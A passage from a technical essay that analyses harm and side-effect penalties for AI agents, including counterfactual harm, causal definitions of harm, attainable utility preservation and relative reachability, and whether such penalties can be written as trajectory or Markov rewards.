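| Dies with or without treatment | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The expected harm is the share of patients who live only if untreated, which is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefit is the share who live only if treated, which is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which equals the rise in the survival rate from 0.5 to 0.8.

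If a patient dies after treatment 2, we know the patient was allergic, but there is still an even chance that the patient was robust and would have recovered untreated, so the harm is 0.5. A patient who dies after treatment 1 can't have been robust, so the harm is 0.

The expected harm-penalized utility is 0.8 for treatment 1, 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2, and 0.5 for no treatment. Any positive λ makes treatment 1 the best choice. If only treatment 2 is available, the agent gives it if λ is below 3 and otherwise leaves the patient untreated.

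A trial can't distinguish the two treatments, just as it couldn't distinguish the inert drug from the reversing one. In both columns of the table, the first two rows add up to 0.8, the survival rate with treatment, and the first and third rows add up to 0.5, the survival rate without it.

Suppose that some of the patients who would live with or without treatment 1 would instead die if treated, and that an equal number of those who would die either way would instead be saved by it. The survival rates with and without treatment stay the same, but the expected harm rises. More patients can be switched in this way until none are left who would die either way, so the same two survival rates are compatible with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2.

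### Harm aversion is different from risk aversion

Richens and colleagues use an investment example to test whether ordinary risk aversion is enough to make an agent avoid harm. Alice invests $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default is to leave the investment unchanged.

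An assistant that maximizes the expected return chooses K = 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. A risk-averse assistant subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return. The clever trade adds $10 without affecting the variance, so it always scores higher than leaving the investment alone. Yet this assistant never chooses it, because multiplying the investment scores higher still when the weight on variance is below about 0.003, and cancelling does when the weight is above that. The variance includes market swings that Alice would have faced anyway, and the assistant gives up part of her expected return to remove them.

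A harm-averse assistant never cancels. The clever trade can't leave Alice worse off than the default, so it causes no harm. Multiplying the investment leaves her worse off only when the return is negative. Each unit of K above 1 adds about $8.33 to the expected harm and $100 to the expected return. The assistant therefore chooses K = 20 if λ is below about 12, and the clever trade if λ is higher.

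So even with λ = 10, harm aversion permits the most extreme gamble available. If Alice dislikes large losses whatever their cause, her utility function has to reflect that separately.

### Choosing a dose

Richens and colleagues also apply their measure to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They use a published model, fitted to a meta-analysis of randomized trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve:

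y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

Here a is the daily dose in milligrams, f is a smooth curve, θ₁ and θ₂ are coefficients that vary randomly, and ε is residual noise. Utility is the improvement in symptoms, and the default is a dose of zero.

The most effective dose is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Near the most effective dose, a small reduction greatly lowers the expected harm but hardly changes the average improvement. Halving the harm lowers the improvement by only 0.2%, and removing 90% of the harm lowers it by 2%. By the model's published parameters, a dose of 17.3 mg removes roughly three quarters of the harm and lowers the improvement by about 1%, while removing 90% of the harm requires a dose of about 16.3 mg.

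These are large percentages of a tiny amount. At 19.3 mg, the same parameters give an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an expected improvement of about 10.4 points. This is why even a λ of 100 lowers the dose by only 2 mg. The paper defends such a heavy weight by arguing that medicine demands a high ratio of benefit to harm.

The calculation also assumes that a patient would have had the same noise ε at either dose, so ε cancels when we subtract one outcome from the other. If ε were instead independent at each dose, the expected harm would be larger, but the model would fit the trials equally well, so we can't tell from the trials which assumption is right.

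### A rival definition

In some cases, an action seems harmful even though the person would have been no better off without it. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a moment later a cannonball hits his body that would have killed him anyway. He would have died either way, so on the comparative account the heart attack didn't harm him. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, take this as a reason to base harm on a more elaborate theory of causation. On their definition, an action harms a person if

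- the person's utility is below a *default utility* d, and
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

We test for causation by changing the action and checking whether the outcome changes, but we may hold other variables at their actual values. If we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill Batman and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

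The default utility d distinguishes harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman keeps golf clubs he might have given to Robin, Robin doesn't fall below d, because he has no claim to them. A waiter in the United States who gets no tip does fall below d, because waiters there can expect one. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing d. They regard disagreement about it as a virtue of the definition, since it shows what people are really arguing about.

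Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend the definition to amounts. If u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome and u(o′) that of the better one, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

for whichever alternative makes this largest. Averaging over the possible values of the noise gives the expected harm, though they also consider weighting small probabilities differently, as people often do.

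With d set to the utility of being cured, treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.2, because it counts as the cause of death for all of the 20% of patients who die on it. It kills them before the disease can. On treatment 1, 20% of patients also die, but 80% of those would have lived on treatment 2, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Both definitions rank treatment 2 as more harmful, but under this definition the gap is 0.04 instead of 0.1, and treatment 1 is no longer harmless.

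### The dispute over defaults and causes

Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Withholding treatment 2 would then be preferable to giving it, although the treatment saves far more people than it kills. This is a problem for anyone who only minimizes harm. It affects the harm-penalized utility only if λ is above 3. A designer who sets λ that high has chosen to forgo saving more than four lives to avoid killing one patient.

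Richens and colleagues also describe a doctor who prescribes the drug that clinical guidelines recommend, and whose patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the measured harm is zero, but they say this is true only in the trivial sense that no action is worse than itself. Someone who wants to know whether the drug harmed the patient should compare it with no treatment, even if the doctor was right to prescribe it.

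They object that causing a bad outcome isn't enough for harm. Suppose an officer must decide whether to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter fires. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so on the rival definition the officer harmed the soldier. That is hard to accept, because the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But the reasoning is the same as in Batman's case, where most people find the result convincing.

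Richens and colleagues handle cases like Batman's with *path-specific harm*, which counts only some of the routes by which an action affects a person. Suppose Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have robbed him. To find the direct harm, we assume that Eve doesn't rob him in either case and compare Alice's robbery with no robbery. Beckers and colleagues object that modellers who can choose the paths can get the result they want.

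Richens and colleagues defend that freedom with two stories that have the same causal model. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead, which prevents Eve from torturing him to death. Many people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first story. No formula that depends on the causal model alone can give both answers, so something else must differ. It could equally be the choice of paths or the default utility, and neither side has a rule for making its choice.

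Beckers and colleagues also prove that deciding whether an action caused harm in their sense is computationally intractable in general, but they expect real models to be small enough to check every possibility. Richens and colleagues doubt this, since even their simple dose model has infinitely many possible doses and outcomes.

### What the transition function leaves out

Both definitions need a structural causal model, a utility function and some kind of default, but they use different parts of the model.

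| Measure | Default | Outcomes compared within one case | Intermediate events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual harm | an action | under the actual and default actions | not needed |
| Path-specific harm | an action and a set of paths | under the actual and default actions | needed |
| Harm as causation below a default utility | a utility | under all available actions | needed |

The figure of 0.16 for treatment 1 shows why the rival definition needs to compare all the actions. We get 0.16 by assuming that the two treatments fail independently. If exactly the same patients died on both, treatment 1 would have an expected harm of 0, and if no patient died on both, it would be 0.2. Intermediate events matter in Batman's case because knowing that he would have died either way doesn't tell us what killed him.

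When outcomes depend on chance, the transition function doesn't determine how a single patient's outcomes under different actions are related. Treatments 1 and 2 have the same transition probabilities. Attainable utility preservation compares averages, so it would assign them the same penalty if its auxiliary rewards depended only on whether the patient lives.

The problem recurs at every step of a longer process. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the *harm rate* at each time step as the share of individuals in a given state who do worse under one action than they would have done under an alternative with a worse average outcome. This share can be large even when the first action is much better on average, if its effects vary enough from person to person.

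Some statisticians think that decisions shouldn't depend on such quantities. According to *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), Sarvet and Stensrud object that there is no direct evidence that groups such as "patients who live only if untreated" exist. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) adds that ranking treatments by counterfactual harm can produce a cycle, such as A above B, B above C, and C above A.

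Suppose there are three equally common kinds of patient, whose health would be 3, 2 and 1 respectively on treatment A, 2, 1 and 3 on treatment B, and 1, 3 and 2 on treatment C. Two thirds of patients would be worse off on B than on A, on C than on B, and on A than on C. Whichever treatment a doctor picks, most patients would have done better on one of the others. The harm-penalized utility avoids this cycle by comparing every treatment with the same default, which gives each treatment a single score.

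The 2025 paper instead proposes *interventionist harm*, which uses only the average outcome under each action. A trial can measure these averages without any assumption about how one patient's outcomes under different treatments are related, but the averages are the same for treatments 1 and 2.

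## Can the penalty be written as a trajectory reward when the environment is known?

The penalty can be written as a trajectory reward if the causal model and the baseline are both fixed. Some penalties already come as ordinary rewards. Stepwise attainable utility preservation, for instance, gives a reward table for a known building, such as the one with penalties of 0.9 for entering room A and 9 for entering room B. Turner and colleagues observe that their penalized reward defines a new decision problem with the same states, actions and transition function as the old one. Summing the discounted rewards along a trajectory gives the function f.

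Turner's agent learns the table of auxiliary Q-values while it learns the task, so nobody has to fill it in by hand. The paper proves that the penalized reward and its Q-values both converge. During training the reward keeps changing, so it is a fixed function only in the limit.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this easy case. Take any reward R(s, a, τ) that depends on the transition function, and any particular τ. Then there is an ordinary Markov reward that ranks all policies the same way under that τ. To find it, hold τ fixed and define

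R_τ(s, a) = R(s, a, τ)

The theorem's other half is negative: unless the dependence on τ makes no difference to the ranking, no single reward works for every τ.

Skalse and Abate give little weight to their positive result, because to write a reward for "always be able to return to the start", a designer would have to list every state from which the agent can reach the start. That takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments the designer doesn't know. Turner's agent avoids this manual work only because it applies a formula to whatever environment it is in.

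The theorem covers penalties that depend on the current state, the action and τ, but not penalties that change with elapsed time or depend on what would have happened to a particular patient.

### Adding a clock or a simulated state

Under the inaction baseline, the penalty for a state also depends on the time. A trajectory reward can include this penalty directly, because the number of steps that have passed can be read from the trajectory. A Markov reward can include it only if the designer adds the time to the state, replacing s with the pair (s, t), which is called *state augmentation*.

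If the environment involves chance, the baseline state at step t is random. As long as the simulation draws it independently of what actually happens, the clock is still enough. The designer averages the penalty over the possible baseline states:

c(s, t) = Σ P(s′ at step t) · d(s; s′)

If this average is too hard to calculate, the designer can run one simulation alongside the real episode and use the pair (s, s′) of actual and simulated states instead. With 100 states and episodes of 20 steps, there are 2,000 pairs of state and time, and 10,000 pairs (s, s′). The agent shouldn't see s′, because it could then wait until a vase happened to break in the simulation and break the real one without penalty.

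Neither method works for a penalty that compares the actual and baseline events under the same noise. The patient's actual outcome is then evidence about what would have happened otherwise, so the designer can't average over the baseline separately.

### The general case

The argument that follows is an original derivation, not a published theorem, though it uses only standard probability theory.

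Let u be all the hidden noise in one run of the environment, including gusts, coin tosses and unrecorded traits. Let h be the trajectory, meaning the complete recorded history. The structural causal model gives the probability P(u) of each value of the noise and the rule by which noise and actions produce states. The penalty C(h, u) can depend on u, so it can compare what happened with what would have happened under the baseline with the same noise. For example, C might be 1 if a treated patient died but would have lived without treatment, and 0 otherwise.

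C isn't a trajectory reward, because h doesn't include u. We replace it with its average over the noise, given the history:

r(h) = E[C(h, u) | h]

Suppose we sort many runs into groups with the same history, average C within each group, and then average over all the groups, weighted by size. The result is the same as averaging C over all the runs at once. This is the law of iterated expectation, and it gives, for every policy π,

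E[r(h)] = E[C(h, u)]

where both expectations are over the runs that π produces.

It remains to show that r is the same function for every policy. This isn't obvious, because the runs in each group come from an agent that was following some policy, and another policy might have produced a different mix of noise values. The probability of a history and a noise value together is

P(h, u | π) = P(u) · k(h, u) · π(a₀ | h₀) · π(a₁ | h₁) · …

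Here hₜ is the history up to the agent's choice at step t. The factor k(h, u) is 1 if the noise u and the actions in h lead to exactly the states in h, and 0 if they don't. To get the probability of u given h, we divide by the sum of this expression over all noise values. The policy's factors don't contain u, so they are the same in every term of the sum and cancel:

P(u | h) = P(u) · k(h, u) / Σ P(u′) · k(h, u′)

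Nothing on the right depends on π. The agent had only the recorded history to go on, so its choices reveal nothing about the noise that the rest of the history doesn't. (If no policy can produce h, the denominator is zero and r(h) can be any number.)

The trajectory reward is therefore

f(h) = G(h) − β · r(h)

where G is the return from the task and β is the weight of the penalty. Every policy has the same value under f as under the original objective, so the two also rank all policies alike. If the noise is continuous, integrals replace the sums, and C must have a finite expectation.

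This f may be hard to compute. Turner's boards allow five actions and up to 20 steps, so there are about 95 trillion action sequences. Instead of storing a table, a program could calculate r for just the history that occurred, but it would have to contain the causal model.

### What the proof assumes

The policy's factors cancel only if the agent's actions depend on nothing but the recorded history and independent randomness. Suppose a doctor can recognize robust patients, who would recover untreated, but doesn't record which patients are robust. If she gives treatment 2 only to patients who aren't robust, everyone who dies on it would have died anyway, so each death should have a harm score of 0. If she gives it only to robust patients, each death should score 1. Her records show "treatment 2, died" in both cases, so no fixed score for that record is right for both policies.

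Recording what she saw fixes this. Richens and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no hidden variable influences both the action and the outcome. This assumption is easier to guarantee for a program with logged inputs than for a human doctor.

The baseline also has to stay the same when the agent's policy changes. "No treatment" and "always do nothing" satisfy this condition. The stepwise inaction baseline does too, although Krakovna and colleagues describe it as following the agent's policy until the last step and then doing nothing. The history records the state the agent had reached by then, so the penalty depends on the policy only through the history. A baseline that depends on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose would violate the condition.

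For penalties that depend on noise, knowing the environment has to mean knowing the structural causal model, since the inert drug and the reversing one have the same transition function τ. Skalse and Abate need only τ because the rewards in their theorem take only τ as input.

Finally, the objective has to be an expected value. If a designer requires the probability of harm to stay below 1% and doesn't care how far below, replacing C with r won't help, for the same reason that no trajectory reward could express the box-delivery threshold.

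### Scoring the two treatments

In the model of the two treatments, u consists of the patient's three hidden traits, and r is the harm already worked out for each outcome. It is 0.5 for a death after treatment 2 and 0 for a death after treatment 1. It is also 0 for survivors, because they couldn't have done better untreated.

| Recorded history | Share of those given this option | Harm score r | Utility minus λr |
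|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1, lived | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Treatment 1, died | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 2, lived | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Treatment 2, died | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5λ |
| Untreated, lived | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Untreated, died | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The average harm score is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for treatment 2, the same as the expected harms calculated earlier. A hospital could apply this table to its records without asking what would have happened to anyone.

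Richens and colleagues mention that one could score deaths after treatment 2 lower than deaths after treatment 1. The derivation shows that the difference should be 0.5λ. They call the harm-penalized utility a counterfactual objective because nobody can evaluate it without the causal model. But their measure of harm is already an average given the context, action and outcome, so once the model is fixed, the harm-penalized utility depends only on those three things. It is then a factual objective by their own definition. Their case against factual objectives concerns what happens when the environment changes.

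The scores are correct on average but can be wrong about individuals. Each patient who died after treatment 2 would either have lived without treatment or have died anyway, but all of them get a score of 0.5.

How closely the score matches the true harm depends on what the history records. For example, Alice's AI assistant can multiply her investment or cancel it. If it multiplies the investment by 20 and she loses $2,000, she would otherwise have lost $100, so the harm is exactly $1,900. If it cancels the investment and returns $80 to her, the true harm might be nothing or hundreds of dollars, depending on how the market moved. If the history omits the market's later movements, the score is about $51 every time, the average amount by which her return would have exceeded $80.

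### When a Markov reward is enough

The score r(h) depends on the whole history, but it can sometimes be written as a sum of Markov rewards. This is possible if the penalty is a sum of per-step terms, each term depends only on that step's transition and noise, and the noise is independent across steps. Once a step's transition is known, earlier events then give no further information about its term, so we can average the term given that transition alone.

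The windowsill example shows how this can fail. A gust hits one end of the sill, and the vase starts at the left end. This time the agent holds the vase until the gust has passed and then drops it. If the gust hit the left end, the vase would have broken anyway, so the penalty is 0. If it hit the right end, the penalty is 1. The trajectory includes the gust, but the state at the moment of the drop doesn't.

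A Markov reward could subtract ½ for every drop, which would be right on average for an agent without memory. An agent with memory could drop the vase only after a gust on the left, for a true average penalty of 0, or only after a gust on the right, for a true average penalty of ½. The Markov reward would give an average penalty of ¼ in both cases. Adding whether the baseline vase is broken to the state would make the correct penalty Markov again. If the log leaves the baseline state uncertain, the designer can add the probability of each baseline state given the history so far.

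Without such additions, a Markov reward may not exist even for memoryless agents. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks cannot be captured by any Markov reward, whether the task is a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state.

A harm penalty can have the same form. Suppose a robot gives a patient painkiller A or B in the morning and again in the evening, and two doses of the same drug are harmful. The state contains only the time of day, so a Markov reward assigns four numbers, one to each drug at each time. The values of "A then B" and "B then A" add up to the sum of all four (with the evening ones discounted), and so do the values of "A twice" and "B twice". The two safe policies therefore can't both have higher values than the two harmful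 ones. A trajectory reward can subtract a penalty when the drugs match, and so can a Markov reward if the state includes the morning's drug.

Designers can check whether they need to enlarge the state. For a known finite environment, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds a Markov reward for a task or reports that none exists. It computes how often each policy visits each state, then solves linear inequalities, all in polynomial time. But designers have to write out the task first, and a full ranking of policies includes every one. With 20 states and four actions, there are over a trillion policies, even counting only those that always take the same action in the same state.

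### The future-task reward

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues turns a side-effect penalty into a reward for keeping options open. It treats the discount factor γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. When the task ends, the agent may get a new one, which starts from whatever state it has left the environment in. The simplest version of the reward is

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

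Future task i is to reach state i, and F(i) is its probability. Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of state i from s, with discount factor γ. D(s) is 1 if the episode ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise, and β sets the weight of future tasks. In a known environment, the reward built from these terms is Markov and depends only on the current state.

But it gives the agent a reason to interfere. In an example from the paper, the environment moves irreversibly from state 1 to state 2 unless the agent prevents it. The agent gains by preventing the move whenever F(1) > (1 − γ) · F(2). With γ = 0.99, the designer could remove this incentive only by making state 2 at least 100 times as likely as state 1 to be a future goal.

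The full version therefore takes the baseline state s′ as a second input and replaces Vᵢ(s) with

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(N, N′)]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to reach state i, and N′ is the number a reference agent needs from the baseline state. In a deterministic environment, this is the smaller of the two reachabilities. Since the relative reachability penalty is the shortfall from the baseline's reachability, the reward and the penalty add up to that reachability, which the agent can't affect.

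We can check this in the two rooms, with γ = 0.9 and a baseline of staying in the hall. The table shows averages over the three possible goals, leaving out β and D.

| Where the agent is | Future-task reward | Relative reachability penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.933 | 0 | 0.933 |
| Room A | 0.870 | 0.063 | 0.933 |
| Room B | 0.300 | 0.633 | 0.933 |

From room B the agent can reach only room B, and the reference agent needs one step to get there, so the reward is 0.9/3 = 0.3. Since the reward and the penalty add up to a constant, adding the reward has the same effect as subtracting the penalty, at least if all episodes have the same length.

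The rewriting doesn't reduce the information the designer or agent needs. The formula no longer subtracts anything, but Vᵢ still depends on what two hypothetical agents could do, and therefore on the transition function. In the experiments, the agent estimated the reward from a sample of ten possible future tasks.

The conditional expectation solves a problem that the paper raises about environments involving chance. Suppose a person about to walk into a room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the person, but it also shouldn't break the vase in the other 90% of cases. Krakovna and colleagues would like to compare the agent's effects with what would have happened under the same random seed, the number that fixes all the chance events in a simulation. They say it is unclear how to do this outside simulated environments.

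Given a structural causal model, we can score a trajectory by averaging the penalty over the seeds compatible with its history. In this example, the penalty is 1 for breaking a vase that would otherwise have survived. If the agent breaks the vase and the log ends before the person arrives, the score is 0.9. If the log also records the person stumbling into the place where the vase stood, the score is 0, and if it records the person walking safely past, the score is 1.

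The same averaging works for the future-task reward. Fixing the seed makes the environment deterministic, so the paper's proof that the agent never gains by interfering holds for each seed and therefore on average. But the designer would need a model of how this person would have moved if the agent had left the vase alone. Such models are rarely available outside a simulator.

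## Can one trajectory reward do the job in every environment?

No single trajectory reward can reproduce these penalties in every environment. Each function derived so far fits one building or one causal model. If a policy produces the same trajectories with the same probabilities in two environments, any trajectory reward gives it the same value in both. So if a penalty reverses the ranking of two such policies between the environments, no single trajectory reward can reproduce both rankings.

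### Swapping the locks

We compare two policies in the building from earlier, where the door to room B locks behind the agent, and in a second building, where the door to room A does instead. We use the scaled penalties of attainable utility preservation.

| Policy | Trajectory | Penalty, first building | Penalty, second building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter A and stay | hall, enter A, A, wait, A, wait, … | 0.09 | 0.9 |
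| Enter B and stay | hall, enter B, B, wait, B, wait, … | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The agent never tries the door from the inside, so each policy produces the same trajectory in both buildings. If the rooms are equally useful for the task, the penalized objective ranks A above B in the first building and B above A in the second. To match both rankings, a trajectory reward would have to score A's trajectory both higher and lower than B's. Letting the reward depend on the whole history doesn't help, because the history doesn't show whether the door opens from the inside. The ranking also reverses under relative reachability and under a rule that subtracts a point for entering a room with no way back.

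A larger task reward can keep the ranking of A and B the same in both buildings, but the rankings of other policies can still reverse. Suppose the task is worth 2 points in room A, 1 point in room B and nothing in the hall, and the penalty has a weight of 1. Entering A now beats entering B in both buildings. Now suppose an agent tosses a coin once and either enters A or stays in the hall for good. In the first building, this policy has a value of half of 1.91, or 0.955, compared with 0.1 for entering B. In the second building, it has a value of 0.55, compared with 0.91 for entering B. The ranking of these two policies reverses, although each policy produces the same trajectories with the same probabilities in both buildings.

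### When dependence on the environment makes no difference

Skalse and Abate call the rewards R(s, a, τ) in their theorem *modal rewards*, and they call a modal reward *vacuous* if one ordinary reward ranks all policies the same way under every τ. The negative half of the theorem is that no ordinary reward is robustly equivalent to a non-vacuous modal reward.

The theorem does little more than restate the definition, and they call it "immediate from the definition" in their proof. The main task is to show that a particular penalty isn't vacuous. The example of the two buildings shows this for the penalties above. It also goes further than the theorem, because it rules out every trajectory reward rather than only Markov rewards.

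It isn't enough to point out that τ appears in the formula. Skalse and Abate mention that a modal reward may differ from an ordinary one only by *potential shaping*, which adds a term of the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. Suppose a designer wants the agent to keep its way back to the hall open, and lets Φ be the reachability of the hall. In the first building, with γ = 0.9, Φ is 1 in the hall, 0.9 in room A and 0 in room B.

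| Policy | First step | Each later step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Enter A and stay | −0.19 | −0.09 | −1 |
| Enter B and stay | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The agent loses one point when the door to B locks, but it loses just as much in total if it never leaves the hall. The Φ terms cancel in the sum, except for −Φ of the starting state. Swapping the locks changes the rewards for individual steps but not the totals. So this term depends on the building but gives the agent no reason to avoid the room that locks.

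### One rule for many buildings

A designer who can't write one reward that works in every environment can still write one rule that produces a suitable reward for each. Skalse and Abate sketch a general method based on *affordances*, which are tasks the agent could perform from its current state, each with its own reward and discount factor. The agent's main reward may depend on Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′), the highest total discounted rewards it could achieve for affordance i from the states before and after a step.

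For the instruction "always be able to return to the start", the affordance gives a reward of 1 for entering the starting state, with a discount factor close to 1. The main reward is the task reward multiplied by tanh(V(s′)), which is 0 when V is 0 and approaches 1 as V grows. V is 0 in any locked room, so the agent gets no reward there.

The agent learns a separate table of Q-values for each affordance while it learns the main task. It needs a method such as Q-learning, which can estimate the value of returning to the hall even while the agent is doing something else. Skalse and Abate expect this approach to converge in small environments but did not implement it. They also worry that an agent that spends most of its time on high-reward actions will learn too little about its other options.

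They give a practical reason for wanting such objectives. A simulator may underestimate how easily a robot can slip into an unsafe state. If it does, an agent trained to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one may do better in the real world than an agent trained only to avoid the unsafe states.

### Swapping the treatments

A stronger version of the argument keeps even the transition function the same. Suppose the two treatments from the earlier example swap mechanisms, so that treatment 1 now kills patients who are allergic to it and treatment 2 has no effect on patients who are resistant to it.

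| | Survival rate in both cases | Expected harm, original mechanisms | Expected harm, swapped mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The treatments' harm-penalized utilities, 0.8 and 0.8 − 0.1λ, therefore swap. The probability of each recorded history stays the same, so every trajectory reward gives each treatment the same value as before and can't reproduce the swap.

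The theorem about modal rewards doesn't cover this case, because the swap leaves τ unchanged, so a modal reward can't change either.

The result doesn't depend on the details of the harm formula. The harm rate in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* counts the people who do worse under the action that is better on average. Its ranking of the drugs also reverses if we compare each treatment with no treatment. The swap exchanges the drugs' labels, so any measure that rates one mechanism as worse than the other must reverse its ranking. Interventionist harm doesn't reverse here, but only because it can't distinguish the two drugs.

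### The theorems about harm

Richens and colleagues prove more general results for single decisions. They call an action *strictly harmful* if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if a policy that maximizes it sometimes takes such an action. The theorems concern shifts that change only how actions lead to outcomes, through a new mechanism or a new noise distribution.

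Their Theorem 2 shows that the harm-penalized utility is never strictly harmful, for any utility function, environment, default action and positive λ. An agent maximizing it would not choose an action if another had at least as much utility and less harm, because the other action would score higher.

The other two theorems assume *outcome dependence*, which means that the best outcome of each action considered is better for the person than the worst outcome of any other. This rules out, for example, a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated.

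By Theorem 3, if outcome dependence holds for the default action and at least one other action, then some shift makes maximizing expected utility strictly harmful. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing an environment in which both actions have the same expected utility but only the default is harmless. An agent that maximizes expected utility may choose either. The failure always involves a tie of this kind, because such an agent never takes an action with less expected utility than another. If there are only two actions, breaking ties in favour of the default avoids the problem.

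Theorem 4 applies to every factual objective and requires outcome dependence for the default and two other actions. The proof uses pairs of environments like the two versions of the treatments. All outcome rates are the same in both environments, so the objective has the same value in both, but the less harmful action differs. An agent could therefore retrain in the new environment until it had learned every outcome rate and still choose the more harmful action.

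Theorem 4, as stated, has an exception. An objective that gives 1 point for the default action and 0 for any other is factual but never strictly harmful, because the default has zero harm and no action can have less. The proof avoids this by restricting the actions available to the agent. In the treatment example, a factual objective can be an exception to the theorem only by leaving everyone untreated, which lowers the survival rate from 0.8 to 0.5. The harm-penalized utility selects the harmless treatment in each version and keeps the rate at 0.8. The exception does not affect the policy ordering, since no factual objective can reproduce the reversal between the two treatments.

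### A shift in the dose model

Richens and colleagues illustrate the danger with their model of aripiprazole. In the original model, the variance in patients' improvement rises with the dose, so a risk-averse objective selects a dose that is lower and less harmful than 19.3 mg a day, the most effective dose. They then add a noise term η(10 − 0.5a), where a is the dose and η is standard normal. Improvement now varies a great deal among untreated patients, and the extra variation shrinks as the dose rises.

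The risk-averse dose is now less effective than 19.3 mg, whatever the weight on variance. They say it is also always more harmful, but that depends on how the noise behaves when we imagine a different dose. By the published parameters, a very risk-averse agent would choose about 16.7 mg.

| Assumption about the noise | Expected harm at 19.3 mg | Expected harm at 16.7 mg |
|---|---|---|
| The new noise and the variation in drug response are separate, and both stay fixed | 0.87 | 0.56 |
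| A single draw determines both, so a patient who does unusually well at one dose does so at every dose | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Both versions predict the same average and spread at every dose. The paper's claim is correct under the second assumption, but under the first, which is the more literal reading of its equation, the risk-averse dose is less harmful. The example therefore unintentionally supports the general result, because the same outcome data are compatible with opposite harm rankings of the two doses.

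### Who gets the new causal model?

One could object that the comparison is unfair because the harm-penalized utility V(a, x, y; M) takes the causal model M as an input, so it changes with the environment, while the factual objective has to stay the same. If the designer of the factual objective also received the new model after the swap, the averaging method for a known environment would produce a new table, with a harm score of 0.5 for a death after treatment 1 and 0 for a death after treatment 2. An agent that kept calculating harm with the old model would keep choosing treatment 1, as would an agent using the old table.

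The theorems don't show that a counterfactual objective is safer than a factual one that somebody keeps up to date, so the objection is correct on that point. Either kind of objective must incorporate information about the new mechanism. But updating the factual objective doesn't produce a universal trajectory reward, because the designer is writing a different reward for each environment.

It also leaves open where the new model comes from. Theorem 2 describes an agent that calculates harm correctly in every environment, but an agent that learns its model from survival rates alone has no reason to change anything after the swap. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the true model is often unknown and suggest penalizing the greatest harm compatible with the outcome rates. That maximum is 0.2 for both treatments, so the agent can't choose between them, and with λ above 1.5 it treats nobody.

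A designer also cannot check the agent's model just by watching what the agent does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives an example with two treatments and a measurement of blood pressure. Two causal models agree on how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery occurs under each treatment. Patients then start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level.

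| Recovery rate with the second drug | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First causal model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second causal model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An agent with either model would have predicted the original results perfectly, but the two agents would now choose different treatments. The original data show only that the advantage of treatment 1 lies somewhere between −0.4 and 0.8. Here even the average outcomes are uncertain, not just who would have recovered under the other treatment. The paper also proves that an observer can't determine from behaviour alone how much harm an AI system believes it is causing.

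### Averaging over possible environments

Another reply is that a designer who doesn't know the environment can assign probabilities to the possible environments. Suppose a coin toss before the agent starts determines whether the treatments have their original or swapped mechanisms. The result of the toss is then part of the hidden noise in one larger environment. That larger environment is known, so a trajectory reward exists for it.

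A death after treatment 1 has a harm score of 0 under the original mechanisms and 0.5 under the swapped ones. Such deaths are equally common in both cases, so the average score is 0.25. The average for treatment 2 is also 0.25. Both treatments have a value of 0.8 − 0.05λ, so the agent is indifferent between them.

This reward is sufficient for a designer who is uncertain between the two environments and wants the best result on average. It ranks every policy correctly by its average value over the two, and without further information no objective could help the agent choose better. But it doesn't reproduce the ranking in either environment. In each environment, one treatment is better by 0.1λ, while this reward gives both treatments the same value.

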